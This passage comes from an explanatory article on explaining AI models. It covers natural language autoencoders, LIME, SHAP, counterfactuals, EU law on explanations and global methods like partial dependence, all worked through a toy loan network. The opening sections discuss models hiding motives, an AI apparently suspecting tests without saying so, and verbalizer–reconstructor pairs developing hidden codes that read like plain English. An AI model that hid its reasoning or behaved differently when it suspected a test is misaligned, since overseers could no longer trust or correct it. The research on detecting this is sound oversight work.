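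An explanation can also get a perfect NSG without correctly describing how the model works, as the formula 50 + 10xg would for both of the bank's networks. A false reason can also raise the score if it usually occurs together with the real one. The error would show up only in cases where one is present without the other, so the score depends on how many of those cases the dataset contains.

A true explanation does not improve prediction when the predictor would have guessed correctly without it. Improved prediction is therefore good evidence of behavioural faithfulness on the cases tested, but only indirect evidence about what happens inside the model. That may be enough for a patient who wonders what the model would output for a slightly different case, but not for an investigator who suspects that a model is hiding its motives. Mayne and colleagues tested models with no obvious incentive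 to mislead, and they say their results may not apply to models that have one.

### Turning activations into text

Investigators may prefer not to rely on a model's explanation of itself. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which produce text from the model's activations instead. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Here the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English.

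The system uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a text z about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Because the raw loss is hard to interpret, the researchers report the share of the variation between activations that the reconstructions capture:

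variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that returned h̄ for every text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Copies of the model cannot do this at first, so the researchers initially trained them on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. This brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. The researchers then trained the two together, rewarding the verbalizer for text that led to a close reconstruction, and the figure rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

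The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, states the standard: "We consider an explanation to be good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction." In early experiments without the initial training, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers now also penalise the verbalizer for straying too far from its initial style.

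### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

The texts can be informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

To test this, the researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the two rebuilt activations. They then pushed the model's real activation in that direction, with a strength α:

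new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

Pushing the activation hard enough eliminated the "rabbit" ending and made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Simply replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push may just have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even number, although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and pushed the activation accordingly. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and a push in a random direction had less effect. The edit did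 not mention odd numbers, so it must have acted on something that affects the choice. However, small changes to the prompt could alter the behaviour.

The verbalizer also produces false claims. Its text about the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Its text about a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and training did not noticeably reduce the number of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur at several points in a text.

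### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, and that this is a more basic problem than invented details.

For example, suppose a verbalizer receives the refused applicant's activation in the loan network, (0, 0.2), and writes: "An unsecured loan of size 0.8. The output layer subtracts points for the missing security." The reconstructor can recover the activation from the first sentence alone, because an unsecured loan of size x always gives (0, 1 − x). The second sentence is false, because the output layer treats both units alike, but the reconstructor can reach zero loss with or without it.

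The paper applies the same reasoning to the edits. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" shows that the word picks out something that affects the rhyme, but not that it is a plan. Nor does the reward edit show that the activation it changed was a belief. This is fair, but the edits still tested something that the loss does not, because the model could have gone on writing about rabbits. They are interventions on the original model, like the swap of Texas for California in the Dallas experiment. Most of the text has not been tested in this way, and the objection is strongest against that part.

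Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted single claims from the texts and found that the reconstruction got worse by a larger amount when the deleted claim was true. The loss may therefore favour true claims, but the pattern was noisy, and the test covered only claims about what the model had read, not about what it was doing with that information.

### False text and good reconstructions

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how far the truth of explanations can diverge from reconstruction quality. They used Anthropic's published code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each claim was true of the text the model had been reading. Claude judged 21% of the claims plausible after the initial training but only 7.6% by the end of the joint training, although the variance explained had risen from 0.61 to 0.70.

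They also started an autoencoder on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. It scored 0.68, almost the same, though only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. A more reassuring result came from starting with descriptions that all ended by demanding the destruction of Carthage. The joint training soon removed the demand, presumably because it took up space and carried no information.

The low percentages may not apply to larger models. For Anthropic's own autoencoder for Opus 4.6, 64% of the claims about themes and 24% of the claims about details were plausible. These percentages are higher than the Qwen autoencoder's, even though Anthropic's autoencoder explained less of the variance. This supports the same conclusion, that a better reconstruction score does not guarantee more truthful explanations.

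Mostly false text can still score well, as a calculation for the loan network shows. Suppose that the verbalizer's text is always correct about whether a loan is secured but gives an invented size. The reconstructor learns to ignore the size and returns the average activation for that type of loan, (1, 0) or (0, 1), with an average squared error of 1/3. Always returning the overall average, (0.5, 0.5), would give an error of 5/6. The variance explained is therefore 1 − (1/3) ÷ (5/6) = 0.6, as high as for some of the Claude autoencoders.

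In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced specific claims in an autoencoder's texts with false ones, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It did for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, though this is a minimum because the method is not very sensitive. Paraphrasing the text did little harm, but hiding the words that carry its content ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the text's gist.

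The two halves of an autoencoder could also develop a private code that looks like ordinary English. The loan verbalizer might write "an unsecured borrower with a two-year credit history" to encode the 0.2, and the reconstructor might learn to decode "two-year" as 0.2. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the applicant would still read the same plausible falsehood about credit history.

Dingeto found such codes in all five ordinary training runs on artificial data where the truth was known. They showed up when a separately trained reconstructor read the texts, because it could use the true claims but mostly not the coded ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. This result rules out codes that depend on exact wording, but it would not rule out the one about credit history,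 which survives translation.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can show whether a verbalizer's explanations are true as an ordinary reader would understand them. If an accurate verbalizer swaps the words "secured" and "unsecured" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it starts, every score stays the same, but every statement about security becomes false to that reader.

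### What independent checks can add

The method can still be useful, because researchers can check its explanations against evidence other than the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they investigated why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, so the researchers looked for faulty training data. They found examples with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language. In another case, the texts suggested that the model had ignored a tool's result in favour of an answer it had already computed, and a graph of the kind used for the Dallas prompt supported this.

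Anthropic also tested whether an AI agent could find the hidden motive of a model that had been deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. The autoencoder greatly improved the success rate, but the agent still failed in most attempts.

Other researchers have also found signs that the texts depend on the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations to form analogies like "king minus man plus woman". The texts mostly named the word that completes the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. A verbalizer that only guessed at a likely topic would not do this.

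The claims that investigators care about most are the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used autoencoders to look for cases in which Claude suspected it was being tested but did not say so. They read the texts the autoencoders produced for 50 points in each response, and counted the response if any of those texts suggested such a suspicion. They counted more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those Claude never voiced a suspicion. Because nobody can directly observe what the model believed, the researchers checked whether the rate changed as expected. It was lower in ordinary use than on tests, tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic, and rose or fell when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested.

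These checks show that the texts reflect something real, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a model would produce the same results if it merely registered that a prompt looked artificial, without believing anything about a test. The paper proposes that researchers label claims about what an activation does as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them, and report them separately from claims that identify the activation. This would take little effort and make the texts harder to misread.

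Another option is to build cases with known answers. Denamganaï wrote a true account of each of about 95 conversations, along with false versions that changed one or two details, and had a language model judge which was true. A score of 0% meant the judge did no better than with mismatched evidence, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. The judge scored between 92% and 100% when it read the full conversation, but 12% for one model and about 25% for another when it read only the autoencoder's text. The texts were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from than at separating true details from false ones.

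Denamganaï then combined this approach with the hint test. Running each question with and without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. The model's activation contained this information, since a simple linear classifier could detect it, but the autoencoder's text never mentioned the hint.

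## Local explanations: the reasons for one prediction

Prose explanations are hard to check partly because they rarely specify which inputs they cover. The standard methods for explaining a single prediction mostly produce numbers, each of which describes something definite about the model at or around one input. These descriptions are easier to test, but the numbers measure quite different things depending on the method.

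### A simple account of a small region

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define a local explanation by means of a distance d between inputs. The neighbourhood of an input a contains every input z within some radius r:

B_r(a) = {z : d(z, a) ≤ r}

A substitute model is a local explanation at an input a if it is simple and matches the original model in the neighbourhood of a about as well as any candidate could. A model counts as simple if some measure of its complexity, such as the number of rules, is under a chosen limit. If all the candidates match poorly, a poor one still qualifies, so it is safer to set a fixed limit on the error as well. A global explanation must meet the same conditions over all the inputs on which people intend to use the model.

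The refused applicant's loan (x = 0.8, g = −1, score 42) shows why this can work well. By straight-line distance, every unsecured loan is within 1.8 of the applicant's, and the nearest secured loan is 2 away. The rule "score = 50 − 10x" is therefore exactly right within any radius below 2. At a radius of 2, the neighbourhood includes a secured loan of the same size, which the rule scores at 42 instead of 58. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, point out more generally that a few simple rules may describe a model within a neighbourhood even when the whole model is too complex to describe.

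The distance depends on how the bank chose to code the loans, though. If it had coded unsecured loans as 0 instead of −1, the nearest secured loan would be only 1 away, and the same rule would fail at a radius of 1.5, even though the bank's lending would be the same.

The main argument for local explanations is that people affected by a decision usually ask about that decision. Local explanations can also expose faults that don't show up in a test score. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. An explanation of a single prediction showed that the classifier was relying on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk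 of the dataset that wouldn't help it classify messages from elsewhere.

### The slope at one point

The gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to each feature. For the refused applicant, x + g is −0.2, so only the network's second unit is active, and the score close to this point is

40 + 10(−x − g)

The slope is −10 for both size and security. The slope for size is useful, since each extra 0.1 of size lowers the score by a point. The slope for security is misleading. Switching to a secured loan raises g by 2 and the score by 16, to 58, but extending the slope that far would predict a fall of 20 points.

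The gradient is still correct, because if g could increase gradually, the score would first fall from 42 to 40, at g = −0.8, and then rise to 58. But the gradient describes only the start of this change, which no real loan can undergo. Like the erasure test that sets security to zero, it depends on scores for loans that cannot exist. For a feature with only two possible values, it is better to compare the two scores directly.

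### A line fitted to the neighbourhood

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced, looks at larger changes. Given a model f and altered versions z of an input, it chooses the simple model h that minimises

Σ π(z)[f(z) − h(z)]² + Ω(h)

Ω(h) is a penalty for complexity. The weight π(z) makes samples count for less the further they are from the original input:

π(z) = exp(−D² ÷ σ²)

D is the distance from the original input, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Altered versions of a text are missing some words, and altered versions of a picture have some patches greyed out. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models for h and capped the number of features in an explanation.

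Suppose that an analyst applies this method to the refused loan, sampling only loans that the bank could really make. With unlimited samples and no penalty for complexity, the best linear fits are:

| Width σ | Effect of one unit of size | Effect of adding security |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10.0 | +12.6 |
| 1 | −9.6 | +7.4 |
| 2 | −4.6 | +2.5 |
| 4 | −1.2 | +0.7 |

As σ shrinks towards zero, the effect of security approaches the true figure of +16. As σ grows, both effects shrink towards zero, because the fit uses one slope for both secured loans, where size helps, and unsecured loans, where it hurts. Each row is the best linear fit for its neighbourhood, and the analyst cannot determine from the network which row to report.

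Choosing the smallest σ doesn't solve the problem. At σ = 0.5, a secured loan counts about one ten-millionth as much as an unsecured loan of the same size, so almost any penalty for complexity would remove security from the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear model if the original is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested measuring how well the explanation fits the samples and reporting this to the user. That would help here, because at σ = 2 the fitted model gives the applicant 45.6 instead of 42, a clear sign that it is missing something. They also noted that the parts an explanation refers to may not suit the model. For example, if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a list of important patches cannot explain why.

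LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Carrillo and colleagues list this as a disadvantage of all methods that study a model only through a sample of its inputs and outputs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of LIME, also warns against overlooking the uncertainty that comes from fitting the explanation.

### Dividing the difference from the average

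SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average output among the input features. The bank's average score is 50 and the applicant's score is 42, so the features' contributions must add up to −8. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

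To calculate SHAP values, an analyst reveals the applicant's features one at a time. After each step, the analyst averages the scores of all the loans that match the features revealed so far, and credits the change in that average to the feature just revealed.

| Order | Average with nothing known | After one feature | After both | Credit to size | Credit to security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, then security | 50 | 50 | 42 | 0 | −8 |
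| Security, then size | 50 | 50 | 42 | −8 | 0 |
| Mean of the two orders | | | | −4 | −4 |

Knowing either feature alone leaves the average at 50, because the high and low scores of the matching loans balance out. Whichever feature comes second therefore receives the full −8, and averaging over both orders gives each feature −4.

With more features, the same calculation is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

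Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, M is the number of features, S ranges over every subset of the other features, and v(S) is the average output when the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. A model with 21 features has more than a million such subsets for each feature, so most software approximates the SHAP values.

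Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. Local accuracy requires the numbers to add up to the prediction, as in 50 − 4 − 4 = 42. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to get zero. Consistency requires that a feature's number not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee these properties, as the fitted score of 45.6 showed.

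The two methods are closely related, however. Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME-style fit produces Shapley values with the right weights. In the loan example, these weights force the fit to give 50 with no features known and 42 with both, so the two values must add up to −8. With only one feature known, the fit should give 50, so its error is that feature's value. The sum of the squared errors is smallest when both values are −4.

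The uniqueness proof applies only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be unknown. Replacing the average over all loans with a single approved loan can put all 8 points on one feature, as the credit-notice example showed.

SHAP values are also easy to misread as predictions of what would happen if an input changed. The applicant might conclude that asking for an average-sized loan would recover the 4 points attributed to loan size, but it would recover 8.

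### Changes that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different decision. Counterfactual methods usually search for the smallest such change, which Carrillo and colleagues consider useful for people who want to overturn an unfavourable decision. The refused applicant's two simplest options are an unsecured loan of average size (x = 0), which scores 50, and a secured loan of the original size, which scores 58. Anyone with access to the network can confirm either score by running the network once.

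The smallest change depends on how the search measures distance. In the bank's coding, cutting the loan to x = 0 is a change of 0.8 and adding security is a change of 2, so an automatic search would return the smaller loan. But an applicant who owns a house might find it much easier to offer security than to borrow less. A helpful lender should therefore give several options and check combinations separately, since an application for a small secured loan also fails.

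### Four answers to different questions

| Method | Size | Security | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −10 per unit | −10 per unit | How does the score respond to a tiny change? |
| LIME (σ = 1) | −9.6 per unit | +7.4 for adding it | Which linear rule best fits similar loans? |
| SHAP | −4 | −4 | How should the 8 points below average be divided? |
| Counterfactual | x = 0 scores 50 | A secured loan scores 58 | What would have passed? |

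All of these figures are correct for the same network and applicant. They seem to conflict only if someone assumes they measure the same thing, which is an easy mistake because software often displays the first three as similar bar charts. For example, the gradient and SHAP both give security a negative number, but the signs mean opposite things. The gradient's −10 means that slightly more security would lower the score, while SHAP's −4 means that the lack of security lowered it.

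Correct SHAP values can also leave out what an applicant most needs to know. A small secured loan (x = −0.8, g = 1) has the same score, 42, and the same SHAP values, −4 and −4. That applicant should ask for a larger loan and ours for a smaller one, but neither could tell this from the SHAP values.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), proved that this kind of problem is general among feature attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is essentially Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy, and means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of simpler functions, such as one for each feature, the model's scores are the sums of those functions' scores. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated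 Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

Suppose someone wants to use the scores to find out how a model behaves near an input, for instance whether a slightly larger loan would raise or lower the model's output. By the theorem, no rule that uses the scores alone can beat random guessing in the worst case. This result requires the model to come from a family flexible enough to change its behaviour far from the input while keeping it the same nearby, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also requires the data used for the average to include some inputs outside that neighbourhood.

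The loan example shows why the result holds. Consider an alternative model that treats size and security separately:

alternative score = s(x) + 4g

The size part, s(x), falls in a straight line from 58 at x = −1 to 44 at x = 0.6, then rises to 48 at x = 1. It averages 51 over the first 80% of the range and 46 over the rest, so its overall average is 50. For the refused applicant, s(0.8) is 46 and the lack of security subtracts 4, which gives 42.

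The alternative model therefore has the same average as the bank's network and gives the applicant the same score. The SHAP values are also the same, because size contributes 46 − 50 = −4 and security −4. But if the applicant asks for a slightly larger loan (x = 0.9), the network lowers the score to 41 and the alternative raises it to 43. A rule that uses only the SHAP values to predict whether the score will rise or fall must give the same answer for both models, so it will be wrong about one of them.

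The general proof works the same way. It keeps any chosen behaviour near the input and changes the model further away until the average has the required value. Completeness makes the scores depend on that average, and linearity lets the features be adjusted separately.

One reply is that this is a worst-case result. It shows that attributions can fail but doesn't measure how often they do, and knowing more about the model can rule out the bad cases. If the bank's model were known to be linear with independent features, each SHAP value would equal the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. A value of −4 for a loan 0.8 above average size would then imply a weight of −5, so a larger loan would certainly score lower. A bank that uses a neural network can't be sure of this from the SHAP value.

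Another reply is to use a method that the theorem does not cover. The gradient for size is −10 in the network and +10 in the alternative model, so it gives the correct answer to the question for tiny changes, but its misleading figure for security shows that it can fail for larger ones. LIME with its usual settings is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it either, but its results still depend heavily on σ.

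Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to find it out. They report that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. To find out whether a loan of x = 0.7 would score higher, the bank can just run the network on it, which gives 43. This is good advice when the question is specific and the model is available. Attributions are more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to ask and has hundreds of features to choose from, as long as they treat a high attribution as a reason to investigate.

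SHAP's defenders can fairly say that it correctly does what it was designed to do, which is to divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features. The theorems are a problem for people who use it for other purposes. Bilodeau and colleagues show that these include some common uses, such as finding features that a model should not rely on and advising people on how to get a different decision.

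### Reading an explanation as a fact about the world

A local explanation describes one trained model, and another model trained on the same data may have a different explanation. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify recordings of the heart's electrical activity, compared networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. All were accurate, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 even for recognising a normal rhythm, a simple task for which few parts of the recording should matter.

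The study treats this disagreement as a failure of consistency, on the principle that models that behave identically should get similar attributions. But two networks with the same average accuracy can still respond differently to particular recordings, so some of the disagreement may faithfully reflect real differences between them. Either way, a doctor should not assume that one network's heat map reveals something new about the heart.

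A feature can also be important to a model without predicting the outcome. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals can all give importance to features that have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose a lender's software adds a random error to each applicant's recorded income and stores the error in another field. A good model would subtract the error to recover the true income. The error is unrelated to whether an applicant will repay, but the model uses it, so a faithful explanation should include it. Readers would be mistaken only if they took this to mean that applicants with larger errors are riskier borrowers.

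### What European law asks for

The leading EU case on explanations of automated decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. The firm that made the assessment told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it supplied even suggested that her credit was very good.

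The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so that the person can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

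This mainly requires reasons for one decision, with enough of the general procedure to make those reasons understandable. A leaflet about how the bank scores loans would not satisfy it unless applicants could tell which of their own data the bank had used. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. The court suggested that, for profiling like this, a national court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual, and the refused applicant's two options would fit it well.

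Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also concerns individual decisions. If a decision involving certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects someone and harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, so the article can apply to loan decisions.

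Article 86's start date is not entirely clear. The Act's timetable, amended by the EU in July 2026 and reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, sets a general start date of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is not among the listed exceptions, so read literally, it already applies. But the rules that classify credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, and it is uncertain whether a refused borrower could rely on Article 86 before then.

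## Global explanations: how a model responds overall

European law mainly entitles people to reasons for decisions about themselves. A regulator inspecting a bank's loan model, or a bank deciding whether to use one, wants to know how the model treats borrowers in general. They need a global explanation, which can mean either a summary of how a model responds on average over a set of inputs or an account that holds for every input.

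### Averages and rules without exceptions

The bank's network gives a loan of size x and security g a score of 50 + 10xg. A global explanation of the first kind is "The average score is 50." One of the second kind is "A larger loan raises the score if it is secured and lowers it if it is not." The average is correct, but only loans of exactly medium size score 50.

Averages are useful to people who make decisions about whole populations. *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning* (2018) argues that one estimate of an overall effect helps someone planning an economic policy more than thousands of local explanations would. Averages are also useful in science, and Doshi-Velez and Kim gave the example of finding out which features govern how galaxies form. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023), researchers who use machine learning to make discoveries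 rely more on global explanations than on local ones because global explanations reflect all of the data.

People also want global explanations to check a model before they use it. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) recommends them to find out whether a model is biased or has learned a quirk of its data. An average effect can reveal such a fault but can't rule one out. Suppose a model takes 5 points off the scores of women who want a business loan and adds 5 to the scores of women who want a car loan. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect of being a woman is zero, although the model uses gender in every one of these decisions.

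To rule this out, the bank needs a statement about every input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define several. A set of features S is a global sufficient reason if fixing those features always fixes the decision, whatever values the other features take:

f(S from a, the rest from b) = f(a), for all inputs a and b

If gender is outside a global sufficient reason, changing it never changes a decision. The loan network's smallest global sufficient reason contains both size and security, because neither determines every decision by itself.

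Bassan and colleagues proved that a model has only one global sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed. It consists of the features that can change at least one decision. A single decision may have a huge number of such minimal reasons. This difference affects how hard it is to find the smallest one. For a decision tree, a computer can find the smallest global set efficiently, but the same problem for one decision is NP-complete, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. The global problem is also easier than the local one for neural networks, but harder for linear models.

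Even an easier global question can be hard to settle. A network with 50 yes-or-no features, one of them gender, has about 560 trillion pairs of inputs that differ only in gender, and testing a sample of them cannot rule out an exception among the rest. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that understanding the entire system is often impossible for complex deep models. Most global methods report averages instead.

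### The average response to one feature

The partial dependence plot, which Friedman introduced in 2001, is the most popular of these methods. To draw one for loan size, an analyst gives every borrower in the data the same loan size, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's outputs. The analyst then repeats this for other sizes:

PD(x) = (1/N) × Σ f(x, cᵢ)

N is the number of borrowers, and cᵢ stands for everything about borrower i except the size of the loan.

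At x = 0.8, the secured half of the bank's borrowers would score 58 and the unsecured half 42, for an average of 50. At x = −0.5, they would score 45 and 55, which again average 50. The plot for size is therefore a flat line at 50. The plot for security is also flat, because the large and small loans cancel out. Someone who saw only these plots would conclude that the network ignores both inputs, although an extra 0.1 of size moves every borrower's score by a point.

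Szepannek (2019), in *How Much Can We See?*, proposed a score for how much of a model such a plot captures:

explainability = 1 − (average squared gap between plot and model) ÷ (variance of the model's outputs)

This score is 0 for each of the two loan plots and 1 for a plot that shows size and security together. In a model of Boston house prices, the best single-feature plot scored 0.512 and the best two-feature plot scored 0.759. A score of 0.931 required six features, but a plot can show only two at a time. Publishing the score beside a plot would show readers when the plot leaves out most of the model.

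### A curve for each person

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) proposed plotting the individual curves that are averaged to produce a partial dependence curve. Each of these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves shows how the output for one person changes as one feature varies and that person's other features stay the same.

For the loan network, every secured borrower's curve rises by 10 points per unit of size and every unsecured borrower's curve falls by 10. The curves form an X, and their average is a flat line through the middle.

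Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in a clinical trial of treatments for depression. They trained a model on 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The model predicted each patient's score on the Hamilton scale, a measure of depression, after 15 weeks. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, which suggests that the choice of treatment makes no difference. But the ICE curves showed that switching from therapy to the drug would change the predicted score by −3 to +3 points, depending on the patient. That spread is almost 20% of the range of scores in the trial, which is large enough to matter to a doctor. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

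A flexible model can produce such a pattern even when it isn't in the data, so they also tested for this. They created 19 artificial datasets in which treatment had the same effect on every patient, trained a model on each, and placed the real plot among the 19 plots from these models. The real plot was easy to pick out, and a random guess would have found it only one time in 20. This supports the view that patients respond differently to treatment, but it doesn't confirm that marriage is the reason.

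ICE plots become crowded when the data include thousands of people, and the analyst still has to work out what separates the rising curves from the falling ones. The loan network has only one other feature to check, while the model in the depression trial has 37.

### Does the size of a loan matter?

Another common global summary is the mean absolute Shapley value. The analyst calculates the SHAP values for every borrower, ignores their signs, and averages them. In the loan network, each feature gets half the difference between a borrower's score and 50, which is 5xg. Its absolute value is 5 times the distance of x from zero. That distance averages 0.5, so the mean absolute Shapley value is 2.5 points for size and 2.5 for security. (With the signs left in, both averages would be zero.)

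The analyst could instead fit the linear model that best imitates the network. The opposite effects of size on secured and unsecured loans cancel out, as they do in a LIME fit over a very wide neighbourhood, and so do the effects of security. The best linear approximation is therefore the constant 50, which explains none of the variation in scores.

One summary gives size as much importance as security and the other gives it none, though both are calculated correctly. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) traces disagreements of this kind to how each method treats interactions, which are effects that features have only in combination. The paper distinguishes three ways to measure a feature's effect. A pure effect excludes interactions, a partial effect gives the feature a share of them, and a full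 effect counts every interaction that involves the feature.

The variance of the bank's scores is 33.3, and all of it comes from the interaction between size and security.

| Type of effect | Size | Security | How it treats the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0 | 0 | Leaves it out |
| Partial (Shapley) | 16.7 | 16.7 | Splits it equally |
| Full | 33.3 | 33.3 | Counts it for both features |

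Loan size alone predicts none of the variation in the model's output, so its pure effect is zero. Once we know whether the loan is secured, its size predicts all of the variation, so its full effect is 33.3. The linear stand-in and the partial dependence plot miss this interaction, while the Shapley value divides it between the two inputs.

Real models show the same pattern. Fumagalli and colleagues trained a model to predict house prices in California and found that an area's median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, because it mattered mainly in combination with other features, particularly latitude and longitude. An analyst who ranked features by their pure effects might have dropped income from the model.

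The mean absolute Shapley value at least shows that loan size affects the score, but it doesn't show how. It would also be 2.5 if each extra unit of loan size lowered everyone's score by 5 points. A regulator needs to know which of these effects loan size has in the bank's model.

### Averaging over people who cannot exist

Partial dependence has another weakness when features are correlated. For example, a model might use a borrower's age and years of work. To find the average output at age 20, the method sets everyone's age to 20, including a 60-year-old who has worked for 40 years. The average therefore includes the score of a 20-year-old with 40 years of work. No such person was in the training data, so the score could be almost anything.

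Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, showed that partial dependence plots can be very inaccurate when features are strongly correlated. In the test data, two features were nearly equal in every case, and the true output was the first feature plus the square of the second. Apley trained 50 small neural networks, each on a fresh sample. The networks fitted the data well, but many of their partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be useful.

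Averaging only over real people does not isolate the effect of age. As a group, borrowers aged about 60 have worked for longer than borrowers aged about 25, so if the model rewarded years of work and ignored age, the average score would still rise with age.

Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages changes in the output instead of the output itself. The analyst divides the feature's range into short intervals and takes only the people whose real value falls in each one. For each of them, the analyst moves the feature from the lower end of the interval to the upper end, keeps everything else fixed, and records the change in output. The curve adds up the average changes from left to right:

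ALE(x) = Σ (average of f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ) over the people in interval k) − constant

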